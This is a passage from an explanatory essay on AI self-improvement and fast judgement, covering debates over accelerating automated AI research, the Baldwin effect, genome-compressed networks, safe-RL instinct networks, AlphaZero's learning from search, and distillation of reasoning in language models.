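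Staff surveys are a weak basis for measuring any of this. METR, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, wrote an outside review of an Anthropic risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also criticises the report for overlooking how much research could speed up before it is fully automated. For example, a person might still have to approve every experiment at a company where everything else has become several times faster.

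### The case for acceleration and the case against

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks AI companies are close to large leaps in self-improvement. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, he argues that research speeds up as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than people. He expects this to be dangerous and opposes it.

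Cunningham and colleagues collect some evidence that supports his view. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company probably wouldn't increase that share so much if it saw no benefit, but the figure measures compute used rather than research progress.

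According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because its curves show no flattening. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a process with k = 0.9 also seems to progress well for the first few rounds.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the same newspaper as Aguirre that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. He said experiments in which models train and improve other models have brought minor gains, without big creative leaps. His point limits what the 26% figure shows, because a company can hand models a lot of routine work without getting any closer to a new idea. But it describes past systems, and the share of work that Claude leads changed a lot within six months.

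In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls it "nonsense" that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself. He points out that self-improving programs have existed for decades in evolutionary computing and reinforcement learning. He says a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world, to improve itself recursively.

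The requirement about hardware is stronger than the economic model needs. With a fixed supply of chips, progress could still accelerate if better algorithms helped research enough. But a shortage of chips may well prevent this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments, and only 10% on final training runs. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the company can test no more of them than before, most of the extra ideas will have to wait. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can make up for fewer chips have been inconclusive. Growing revenue could pay for more chips, but building data centres takes time.

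Bentley's point about testing is harder to answer. As the calculation with eight edits showed, confirming a small gain can take far more effort than finding it. Checking that code runs faster takes minutes, but checking that a new training method helps with real work lasting months could take months. AI can design better tests and run many of them at once, but it can't shorten a test that requires a month of real use.

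Better data from the companies would narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. They also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. If a company gave some teams the new model and others the previous one, with the same budget for experiments, the difference in their results would directly estimate the unknown number in the calculation.

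## Inborn tendencies as a source of fast judgement

Rats avoid a compound in the urine of carnivores without any learning, and a spider can build a web soon after birth. A young rat that had to learn from experience which smells belong to predators might be killed before it learned. Since these animals' judgement doesn't come from their own experience, it must come from natural selection, which shaped it slowly over many generations. Each individual can therefore use that judgement without having to learn it first.

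It is hard to see how selection could produce complicated wiring that is useless until complete, or how a genome could encode the wiring of a whole brain.

### How learning guides evolution

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case of the first problem. Each organism has a network with 20 possible connections, each present or absent, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible networks. Only one of them is useful. A network with 19 correct connections is worth no more than one with none, so selection cannot favour networks that are nearly right, and the search is random.

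Each connection has its own gene, which can fix the connection as present, fix it as absent, or leave it as a switch that the organism can set. The organism sets its switches at random, over and over, and stops if it finds the good network. If any of its fixed connections is wrong, it can never find that network.

If an organism has ten open switches and all its fixed connections are right, each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the good network. The chance that 1,000 guesses all fail is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 38%, so an organism that gets 1,000 guesses in its life has about a 62% chance of finding the good network.

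| Open switches | Chance per guess | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average guesses left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% | 15 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% | 361 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 86% | 560 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | Nearly 100% | 968 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | Nearly 100% | 998 |
| 0 | Certain | 100% | 999 |

Organisms with no wrong genes are also much more common than perfect ones. If half of all genes start as open switches and a quarter are fixed each way, the chance that an organism has no wrong gene is (3/4)²⁰, or about 1 in 315. A population of 1,000 would contain about three such organisms, each with some chance of success. Without open switches, about a million organisms would be needed to produce one good network.

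Organisms that succeed sooner have more offspring. Mating shuffles the genes, so some of the offspring have one more switch fixed correctly than their parents did, and they succeed sooner still. Over the generations, organisms come to inherit settings that their ancestors had to learn. This is the Baldwin effect, named after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Nothing that an organism learns gets into its genes. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning helps by giving value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless.

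Hinton and Nowlan's learning populations found the good network after far fewer than a million organisms, while populations that couldn't learn never solved the problem. Even if a member of a non-learning population had got all 20 connections right by luck, mating with an ordinary partner would probably have broken up the combination. That organism would have had, on average, fewer than one equally good child, so its advantage would have died out.

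The last few switches tended to stay open because, as the table shows, fixing them brought little benefit. Fixing one of ten open switches raises the average number of guesses left over from 361 to 560, a gain of 55%. Fixing the last open switch raises it from 998 to 999, a gain of 0.1%, which selection barely favours. So an instinct may stay incomplete because an animal learns the rest so easily. Another reason to leave something to learning is that it varies from one lifetime to the next, like the location of this year's nest, which no gene could fix.

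*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* objects that these organisms guess at random, which hardly counts as learning. Hinton and Nowlan answer that a better learning method would only strengthen the effect. They concede a more serious limit. If useful wiring usually evolves through small improvements, selection can find it without learning, and the Baldwin effect matters little. Their simulation can't show which case is more common in nature, because they chose a problem that evolution alone could hardly solve.

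### Fitting a brain into a genome

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A complete list of which neurons connect to which takes 302², or about 91,000, bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the human genome at about 10⁹ bits and the wiring of the cortex at 10¹⁵ or more, so the human genome is far too small to list the connections. Anthony Zador, a co-author of the paper, named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in 2019.

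The genome must instead contain rules for building the brain. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is a short rule that can wire up a grid of any size. But wiring a grid isn't enough to produce a skill such as web-building, so Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether a small set of rules could also specify a network that performs a particular task.

In their experiments, a small network plays the part of the genome and produces the weights of a large one. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The labels can stay short even for a huge network, since 34 digits are enough to give each of 10 billion neurons its own. Training goes like this:

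1. Train the large network for a short time on the task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's new weights.
3. Move the large network's weights to the values that the small network gives, only partly at first and later completely. Then go back to step 1.

After 500 rounds, the researchers built the large network from the small one and tested it before it had any training of its own. The table shows the results for recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Random guessing would score 10% on both.

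| Task | Weights in the large network | Weights in the small network | Score before any training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 76% | 89% |

These networks are good at their tasks from the start, as an instinct requires. But their compression is 322-fold in the first row and 92-fold in the last, far less than the 400,000-fold that the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory researchers give for a human brain, according to SciTechDaily. Recognising digits is also an easy task that may need few rules.

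The photograph networks began at a higher score, then improved along the same curve as an ordinary network that had already reached that score, so the head start didn't make them learn faster.

Compression sometimes helped with new tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues took networks built for the photographs and trained them to read house numbers. When they carried over all nine layers, the compressed version did as well as a direct copy of the trained weights while using 92 times fewer numbers. When they carried over only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. But learning was slower than from random weights when they carried over only the last two layers, or when they used a network built for digits to classify clothing. The early layers probably detect edges and other features that most images share,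 while the last layers are specific to the original categories.

In one experiment, a simulated cheetah earned reward for moving forward. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid along on their backs, while networks built from a compressed genome ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones adapted much faster because the others had to unlearn their odd ways of moving. This suggests that a small genome can't encode odd solutions that work in only one setting. However, the compression was only 4.9-fold, and the simulation is much simpler than a real animal.

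Step 2 writes what the large network has learned directly into its genome, which evolution can't do. Hinton and Nowlan point out how hard this would be for an animal, which would have to work backwards through its whole development to find which genes to change. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biologically unrealistic but argue that the Baldwin effect can lead to a similar result. Their experiments show that a few thousand numbers can encode a competent network, but not whether selection could find those numbers.

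### A fixed network that overrules a learner

An inborn tendency can also protect an animal while it learns. A reinforcement learner finds good actions partly by trying random ones, which is dangerous near a cliff. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, gave their agents a second network, called the instinct, that can overrule the first. Simulated evolution sets the weights of both networks, but only the first changes during the agent's life.

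At each step, the learner proposes an action and the instinct produces two numbers, an action of its own and a share s between 0 and 1. The agent then does

final action = s × learner's action + (1 − s) × instinct's action

Suppose the learner's action is a move of 0.08 to the right, towards a hazard. The instinct outputs s = 0.25 and its own action, a move of 0.06 to the left. The combined action is 0.25 × 0.08 − 0.75 × 0.06 = −0.025, a small move to the left. Far from any hazard, s can be close to 1, so the combined action is close to the learner's own.

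The agents moved around a flat area with four danger zones and had to find one of four goals that they couldn't see, using only the reward for getting closer. Grbic and Risi counted the steps that agents spent in danger zones while learning. They also scored how close the agents came to the goal afterwards (scores closer to zero are better).

| Agent | Steps in danger zones | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
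| Evolved learner with evolved instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Evolved learner that never had an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Evolved learner with its instinct switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Random learner with evolved instinct | 33.4 | −13.7 |
| Random learner, no instinct | 75.9 | −13.3 |

Agents that evolved without an instinct could be safe but often failed to reach their goals, whereas agents with one could be safe and still learn. However, the instinct gave limited protection by itself. When Grbic and Risi paired it with a random learner, the agent spent 33.4 steps in danger, less than half as many as without the instinct but far more than 0.05. Much of the safety came from a learner and an instinct that had evolved to suit each other. The goals and danger zones were also the same throughout, and both networks received the agent's position, so the instinct may have partly memorized where the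 danger zones were.

*Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) addressed both of these weaknesses. Its instinct also receives the learner's proposed action as input, so it can work with a learner it wasn't trained with. The paper also dropped the evolutionary search. Grbic and Risi trained an agent to reach a goal with no hazards around, froze it, added hazards and then trained an instinct to keep it away from them. They then combined the instinct with a new, random learner on different tasks, such as pressing the right button or pushing a box. This combination had significantly fewer safety violations than ordinary reinforcement learning and performed similarly on the tasks. The method depends on hazards looking the same to the agent in every task.

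An instinct that blocked every movement would be perfectly safe and useless, so the researchers had to design its reward with care. The reward for a step is

(1 − 100h) × m × 15r

where h is 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere, m is the share of control that the instinct leaves to the learner (the s of the earlier formula), and r is the progress towards the goal. If r is 0.01 and the instinct leaves the learner alone, a safe step earns 0.15 and a step in a hazard loses 14.85. Taking 90% of the control on a safe step reduces the reward to 0.015, so the instinct learns to interfere only when it has to.

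In a hazard, the formula rewards an agent for moving away from the goal. A move of 0.01 away gains 14.85, because the formula multiplies two negative numbers. This may seldom have mattered in training, since the frozen agent was good at heading for its goal, but it shows how easily a simple rule can reward the wrong behaviour.

### Inheriting what to want

Instinct networks come with ready-made actions. An animal can also inherit a reward, or drive, that signals how well it is doing, and learn the actions for itself. Suppose one population of animals finds sweet food in trees and another finds it underground. An inborn habit of climbing helps only the first, while an inborn liking for sweetness helps both, because the animals will learn to climb in one place and dig in the other. However, the liking takes longer to produce useful behaviour, and it does not help with dangers that kill at the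 first mistake.

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms need something like a drive before the Baldwin effect can begin. They must be able to recognise the good network when they find it, or they would carry on guessing. Hinton and Nowlan suggest that some traits that are now inborn may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to reach.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that separate parts of the human brain handle learning and calculate rewards. The neocortex runs a general learning algorithm that builds a model of the world and chooses actions predicted to bring high rewards. Another part calculates those rewards, and also handles things like heart rate and the instinctive reaction to a big hairy spider. The learner could in principle learn almost anything, and the reward calculator steers it towards food, safety and company.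 Byrnes expects engineers to design a learner of this kind and then write their own reward function for it, beginning with whatever is easy and continuing by trial and error.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, similarly suggested in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that emotions may act as "some kind of a value function thing" that evolution has built in. He described a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

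Like the value function in DQN, such an estimate of future reward gives feedback before the final outcome. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A teenager learning to drive can sense straight away that a turn went badly, without a teacher to grade it. Sutskever thinks this is partly why people need so few lessons. He also thinks that a learner could learn without a value function, but more slowly.

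The case of the man with brain damage is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the damage may have affected his thinking as well as his emotions, and that the two are not cleanly separate. If so, we can learn little about what emotions do from his bad decisions.

The comparison also conflates rewards with value functions, which reinforcement learning separates. A reward scores what is happening now, while a value function predicts future reward. Pain is more like a reward, and fear is more like a value function, because it comes before any harm does. A learner can build a value function from rewards. For example, a child who has burned her hand on a stove is afraid of it next time, although she wasn't born with a fear of stoves. In Byrnes's view, evolution has to supply only the rewards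 and perhaps a few ready-made fears, and the rest of the value function can be learned.

Sutskever says that simple drives work in a wide range of situations because they are simple. They can also fail when the world changes. Hunger was a good guide when food was scarce, but it leads many people to overeat now that food is plentiful.

It seems harder to explain how evolution made people care about their standing with others than how it made them like the smell of food. A gene could connect a smell sensor to the brain's reward system, but there is no sensor for social standing. The brain has to work it out from many clues, using concepts it has learned. Sutskever knows of no good explanation for this drive. He considered the idea that evolution rewards activity at a fixed place in the brain, but rejected it because some people lose half their brain in childhood and the usual regions all develop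 in the other half, so the places can't be fixed.

Part of the answer might be that evolution made a few simple signals rewarding, such as a friendly voice or a gentle touch, and that a learned value function extends this reward to things like reputation, though nobody has shown this. It fits fairly well with Patel's own example that people born blind, he expects, still want others to like them, which would make sense if several signals can start the process.

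### What a pre-trained model has instead

What counts as inborn in a language model depends on whether its experience starts with training or with the prompt. Sutskever thinks pre-training is an attempt to do what both evolution and childhood do for people, and that it has no close human equivalent.

Nothing like the genomic bottleneck limits what one model can pass to the next. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights holds 112 billion bits, about 100 times Shuvaev and colleagues' figure for the human genome. Developers can copy all of it into the next version, including everything the model learned, which no animal can do with its brain. This avoids an enormous amount of repeated learning, but it also lets a quirk pass from version to version without being compressed into a small set of rules. The cheetah experiment hints that such compression could remove some bad habits, but nobody knows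 whether that would hold for a language model.

Drives are harder to find in a released model. During reinforcement learning, the scoring rule serves as a drive. Absolute Zero's reward for problems that the solver can only just manage is a little like curiosity. But the scoring rule is outside the model and stops operating when training ends. The model keeps the tendencies that the rule produced, like an animal that keeps the habits it learned from hunger but can no longer feel hungry. The model therefore can't use the rule to learn from a new situation.

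Pre-training may partly substitute for inborn tendencies. Human writing is full of judgements about what went well and what people regret, so a model that predicts text has to learn a good deal about what people value. Sutskever grants that a model might get something like a built-in value function this way, though he doesn't think it's obvious. Even if it does, predicting that a person would regret a decision doesn't by itself change how the model makes later decisions. Someone would have to connect that prediction to the model's learning.

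Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, which their ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years, but he doesn't think it can explain why they learn mathematics and programming so well, because those skills are too recent. He takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning. The results from the photograph networks fit his argument, because inherited weights gave the networks a better start but didn't make them learn faster. An inherited drive might speed up learning more, because it gives a learner feedback sooner, but neither the compression experiments nor the experiments with instinct networks tested one.

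## Turning slow reasoning into fast judgement

A fast judgement doesn't have to be inborn. A child who once counted on her fingers to add 7 and 8 later just remembers that the answer is 15. In computing, this kind of trade goes by the name of amortization. A system pays for a slow computation in advance and stores the result in a form that is quick to use. (The word comes from finance, where it means spreading a cost over time.)

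Suppose working out an answer slowly takes 10 seconds, while a trained network can give it in 0.1 seconds. If training the network takes 100,000 seconds, the time saved exceeds the training time after about 10,100 answers.

A network can answer new questions that resemble the old ones, which makes its stored judgement more like intuition than memory. If the same questions kept coming back, a table of old answers would be enough. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, list amortization among the features of human thinking about causes, and link it to reasoning being slow. Ozturkler, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ThinkSum*, similarly say that repeated use compresses slow reasoning into quick intuitions. They add that some problems will always be hard enough that a person or a model has to slow down.

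### AlphaZero: learning from search

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the program. Later that year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

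Both programs have a network that takes in a position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, used to propose what to play. The other is v, an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network produces both in a single pass, and together they are the fast judgement.

The slow part is a search that simulates many possible continuations. Each simulation has three steps:

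1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly picks the move with the highest total Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it.
2. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the program runs the network on it once.
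3. The program adds the network's value for that position to the averages of the moves that led there.

Suppose the network proposes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three moves, A, B and C. Let U be 2 × P/(1 + N), and let Q be 0 for untried moves. The totals, Q + U, start at 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, so the search tries A first. If A leads to a position valued at −0.2, its total falls to −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, and the search tries B next. If B leads to a position valued at 0.5, its total rises to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the search tries B again. The network's proposal determines which move the search tries first, but it has less influence on a move's total each time the search tries that move.

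After 100 simulations, the search might have tried three possible moves 10, 70 and 20 times. Dividing by 100 gives (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), which becomes the training target for the network's proposal. According to Silver and colleagues, these search probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the proposal does. The search can improve on the network it relies on because it applies that network to positions several moves later, when a mistake is often easier to see. It also uses the rules of the game, which determine exactly where each move leads.

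When the game is over, the program knows the result z, which is +1 if the player in that position went on to win and −1 if the player lost. It then trains the network by gradient descent on the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first part is the squared error of the predicted result. For the second part, we multiply each move's probability in the search's target, π, by the logarithm of its probability in the proposal, p, then add up the products. With the minus sign, this part is smallest when the proposal equals the target. The last part is a small penalty on large values of the weights, θ.

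In the example, the second part is −(0.1 × ln 0.5 + 0.7 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or about 1.23. Its minimum for this target is 0.80. If the network predicts a value of 0.2 and the player wins, the first part adds (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The network computes a score for each move and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient with respect to those scores is the proposal minus the target, (0.4, −0.4, 0). If we could change the scores directly with a step size of 1, A's score would fall by 0.4, B's would rise by 0.4 and C's would stay the same. The new proposal would be about (0.34, 0.46, 0.20), and the second part of the loss would fall from 1.23 to 0.98. In reality, gradient descent changes the weights that produce the scores, so the proposals for similar positions change too.

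The next search then starts from a better proposal, so it wastes fewer simulations on A and can look further into B. Its next target may be better still, so the program's fast judgement and slow search improve each other.

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and saw no human games. In its first run, it used 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

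Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero's training targets came from a search that improved as its network did, while the other network learned from a fixed set of human games.

Most of AlphaZero's computing went into producing the training targets. It used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play games and 64 newer ones to train the network on those games.

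### How well the network plays without search

In a second run, Silver and colleagues trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, then tested it with its search switched off, so that it played the move its network gave the highest probability. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. A 200-point lead in Elo corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

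The network would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program under the usual Elo formula, although this is only a rough extrapolation because the gap is so large. Still, a single pass through the network could play nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, which was rated 3,144 and had used search to beat the European champion two years earlier, in 2015.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of a chess engine's search they could store in a network (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates.

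The network estimates the value of every legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, without looking at the opponent's replies. Since nearly every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data, the network can't play well from memory alone. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, though only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training.

In blitz games on the website Lichess, the network had a grandmaster-level Elo rating of 2,895 against people, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: people tend to resign lost games, the ratings of people and programs on Lichess may not be comparable, and programs may be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

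The next table comes from a separate tournament between programs. The AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero networks learned through self-play, and their middle column gives the rating when the program used only the network's value estimates.

| Player | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, compared with its teacher Stockfish | 2,299 | 2,711 |

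Search adds between 412 and 478 Elo points in all three rows. A player 412 points behind would score about 9% against its opponent. These gaps are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 points, but the comparison is loose because the games, amounts of search and methods of choosing a move differed. Silver and colleagues also note that frequent draws compress Elo ratings in chess.

Ruoss and colleagues couldn't tell whether larger networks would close the remaining gap. Going from 9 million to 136 million weights raised the puzzle score from 88.9% to 94.5%, but then doubling the size added only 0.9 points. In a smaller experiment, they varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same, and the results stopped improving at about 16 layers.

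A better design might help more than a larger network. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network the Leela team designed specifically for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this type outperform theirs at a similar size with less computation. In one position, the Leela network planned to trap a rook, but not when a single pawn was missing from the board. A fast judgement can therefore depend on small details as well as a general impression.

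Ruoss and colleagues trained their network to copy a stored set of Stockfish's results, so it is unlikely to do much better than Stockfish. AlphaZero's network learns from a search that uses the network itself, so the search keeps improving as the network trains.

### From written reasoning to direct answers

Language models can reason slowly by writing out intermediate steps or by following a procedure that combines many quick answers, much as AlphaZero's search combines many quick evaluations. Ozturkler and colleagues give an example with two invented words, "binne" for a furry four-legged creature and "bam" for a simple dwelling. When asked what a binne bam is a place for, a small model gave "people" a probability of 55% and "animals" 44%. In the slow procedure, a model lists five examples of each word. A program then forms all 25 combinations, such as "cat cottage" and "rabbit cabin",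 and averages the model's answers for them. This raised "animals" to 65%.

Developers can distil a slow reasoning procedure into a model by running the procedure, keeping only the final answers, and fine-tuning the same model to give those answers directly. In 2024, researchers tried this with Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion weights. They had no correct answers to train on, so they ran the slow procedure several times per question and trained on the most common answer.

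One task was to join the last letters of several words. Llama 2 was right 30% of the time when it answered directly and 44.5% of the time when it first rephrased the question. After distillation, it answered directly and was right 98% of the time. It did better than when it rephrased the question partly because the vote had removed many wrong answers from the training data. Without the vote, accuracy after distillation was 87.5%. Much of the gain also came from practice at the task, since fine-tuning on the most common of the model's own direct answers raised accuracy to 69.5%.

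Distillation also worked for tracking coin flips described in a text, ignoring misleading opinions in a question, and judging which of two responses was better. On the judging task, the distilled model needed only four tokens per verdict and agreed with people more often than the slow procedure did.

It failed on school mathematics problems. Only about 57% of the training answers were correct, but this probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because the last-letter task had given good results even without the vote, from a procedure that was right less than half the time. The mathematics problems also need a chain of different steps. Suppose a shop buys 12 crates of 8 bottles, a quarter of the bottles break, and it sells the rest for 3 euros each. The answer is 216 euros, but reaching it requires first calculating that there were 96 bottles, then that 72 were left. A model trained only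 on the final number has to learn to compute the other two within its layers.

### Shorter reasoning in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods shorten the reasoning without removing it completely. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) used reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion weights and tested it in a mode that skips the long section of thinking before the answer. On AIME24, a set of competition problems from 2024, accuracy in this mode rose from 29.6% to 37.5%. The answers still contained a lot of written working, averaging 5,300 tokens, about a third of the 16,700 that the original model averaged in its thinking mode.

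A simpler method needs no training. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), researchers made a small reasoning model less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". This cut about 1,000 tokens per answer on MATH-500 with very little loss of accuracy at any level of difficulty, so some of the model's hesitation was evidently unnecessary.

The possible savings are larger when a task needs only a choice or a score, such as whether an email is spam. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) estimates that a language model typically takes 0.5 to 5 seconds to generate an answer, while a specialised model can return a choice or score in 10 to 70 milliseconds, at a cost 40 to 400 times lower. These are one practitioner's rough figures, and he notes that they depend on the models and hardware.

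Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to reduce forgetting, and others have tried using it to improve reasoning. For reasoning problems, the extra information in the teacher's prompt can be a correct solution or an error message. The student then gets feedback on every token instead of a single score for the whole answer.

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods. Earlier work had reported better coding results with one of them, SDPO, than with ordinary reinforcement learning. But that work trained and tested models on the same problems, and only some of the tests used to check the programs were new. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two sets, trained three models on one and tested them on the other. The table gives the change in accuracy on the new problems, in percentage points.

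| Model | Self-distillation (SDPO) | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on the training problems by 18.4 points, even on tests it hadn't trained with, so the model had learned to solve those particular problems. After SDPO, it also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each problem than it did after reinforcement learning.

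The pattern was similar in science. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with SDPO raised its chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for reinforcement learning. But SDPO lowered the model's average score on biology, materials science, physics and tool use by 16.6 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 1.6.

The second method gives the teacher a reference solution to a mathematics problem. Adhinarta and colleagues found that the solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities. Most of the reported gains came from having thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student, so the student picked up thinking-mode habits. This moves behaviour from slow reasoning into a quicker mode, but it doesn't store what was in the solution.

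The paper's mathematics helps explain why a solution in the prompt isn't enough. An ideal teacher would multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time and the factor is 4. Before rescaling, the total for correct answers rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the total for wrong answers stays at 0.8, so after rescaling the teacher is right 50% of the time. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that learning from this teacher moves the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a checker.

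On Qwen3 models, self-distillation gradients were less aligned than reinforcement learning gradients with the direction that would improve results on held-out problems, and they often pointed away from it. AlphaZero's search improves the training targets by testing moves against the rules of the game. In self-distillation, adding a solution to the prompt changes what the model writes next, but it may not make correct answers to other problems more likely.

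### What is lost when the steps disappear

A model that answers without first writing out its reasoning can do fewer computations in sequence. As Byrnes pointed out, a single pass has only as many steps as the model has layers. If a model has 30 layers and writes 1,000 tokens before answering, it can do up to 30,000 layers of computation in sequence, because each token can use the results of the ones before it. If it has to answer at once, it can do only 30. Distillation can teach the model a shortcut, as it apparently did with the last letters, but some problems may have no shortcut that fits in a single pass.

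A model that answers at once also can't spend longer on a harder question. It can't go back and correct a mistake in its reasoning either, because it doesn't write out any intermediate steps.

Self-distillation can damage this ability to reconsider, even when the model still writes out its steps. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) counted words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". Qwen3-8B used far fewer of them when it was given a solution, probably because the solution left little to doubt. But the student has to work without the solution, and copying the teacher's confident style may stop it from checking its work.

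*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports that self-distillation can make a model less accurate. In one test, researchers applied self-distillation to Qwen3-4B, using solutions to mathematics problems, and then tested the model with its thinking mode on. When thinking had also been on during training, accuracy fell by 9.8 points on AIME24, 10.8 on AIME25 and 8.3 on HMMT25, all of which are mathematics competitions. Accuracy stayed about the same when thinking had been off during training.

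This seems to conflict with the finding that a model can do without "wait" and "hmm". But the experiment behind that finding changed only which words the model was likely to write, not its weights, and used MATH-500. Self-distillation changed the weights and was tested on competition problems. A model may be able to drop many expressions of doubt without harm, as long as training hasn't also removed the checking that sometimes follows them.

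The chess network shows another kind of loss. In a winning position, it may give several moves nearly the same top value because each leads to a win by a different route. With no search and no record of its earlier moves, it can start one plan, switch to another and fail to finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule for games on Lichess. If the network's top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, their program used Stockfish to check this and choose among them. The rating of 2,895 therefore includes a little help from search at the end of won games.

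People also can no longer read the steps. Written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, but a wrong intermediate number in the bottle problem is easy to find. If the model writes only "288", the reader has to guess that it left out the broken bottles.

### How far this is self-improvement

AlphaZero trains by ordinary gradient descent, yet it meets several of the conditions for self-improvement. The changes to its weights last, and the improved network helps produce the targets for its next update. Nobody has to supply better examples as it gets stronger. In this respect, it goes further than SELFWRITE, whose gains were close to what chance could produce. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to beating AlphaGo Lee in every game.

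But the procedure never changes. People designed the network and wrote the search, the loss and the update rule. In Yampolskiy's terms, this is improvement within a fixed framework.

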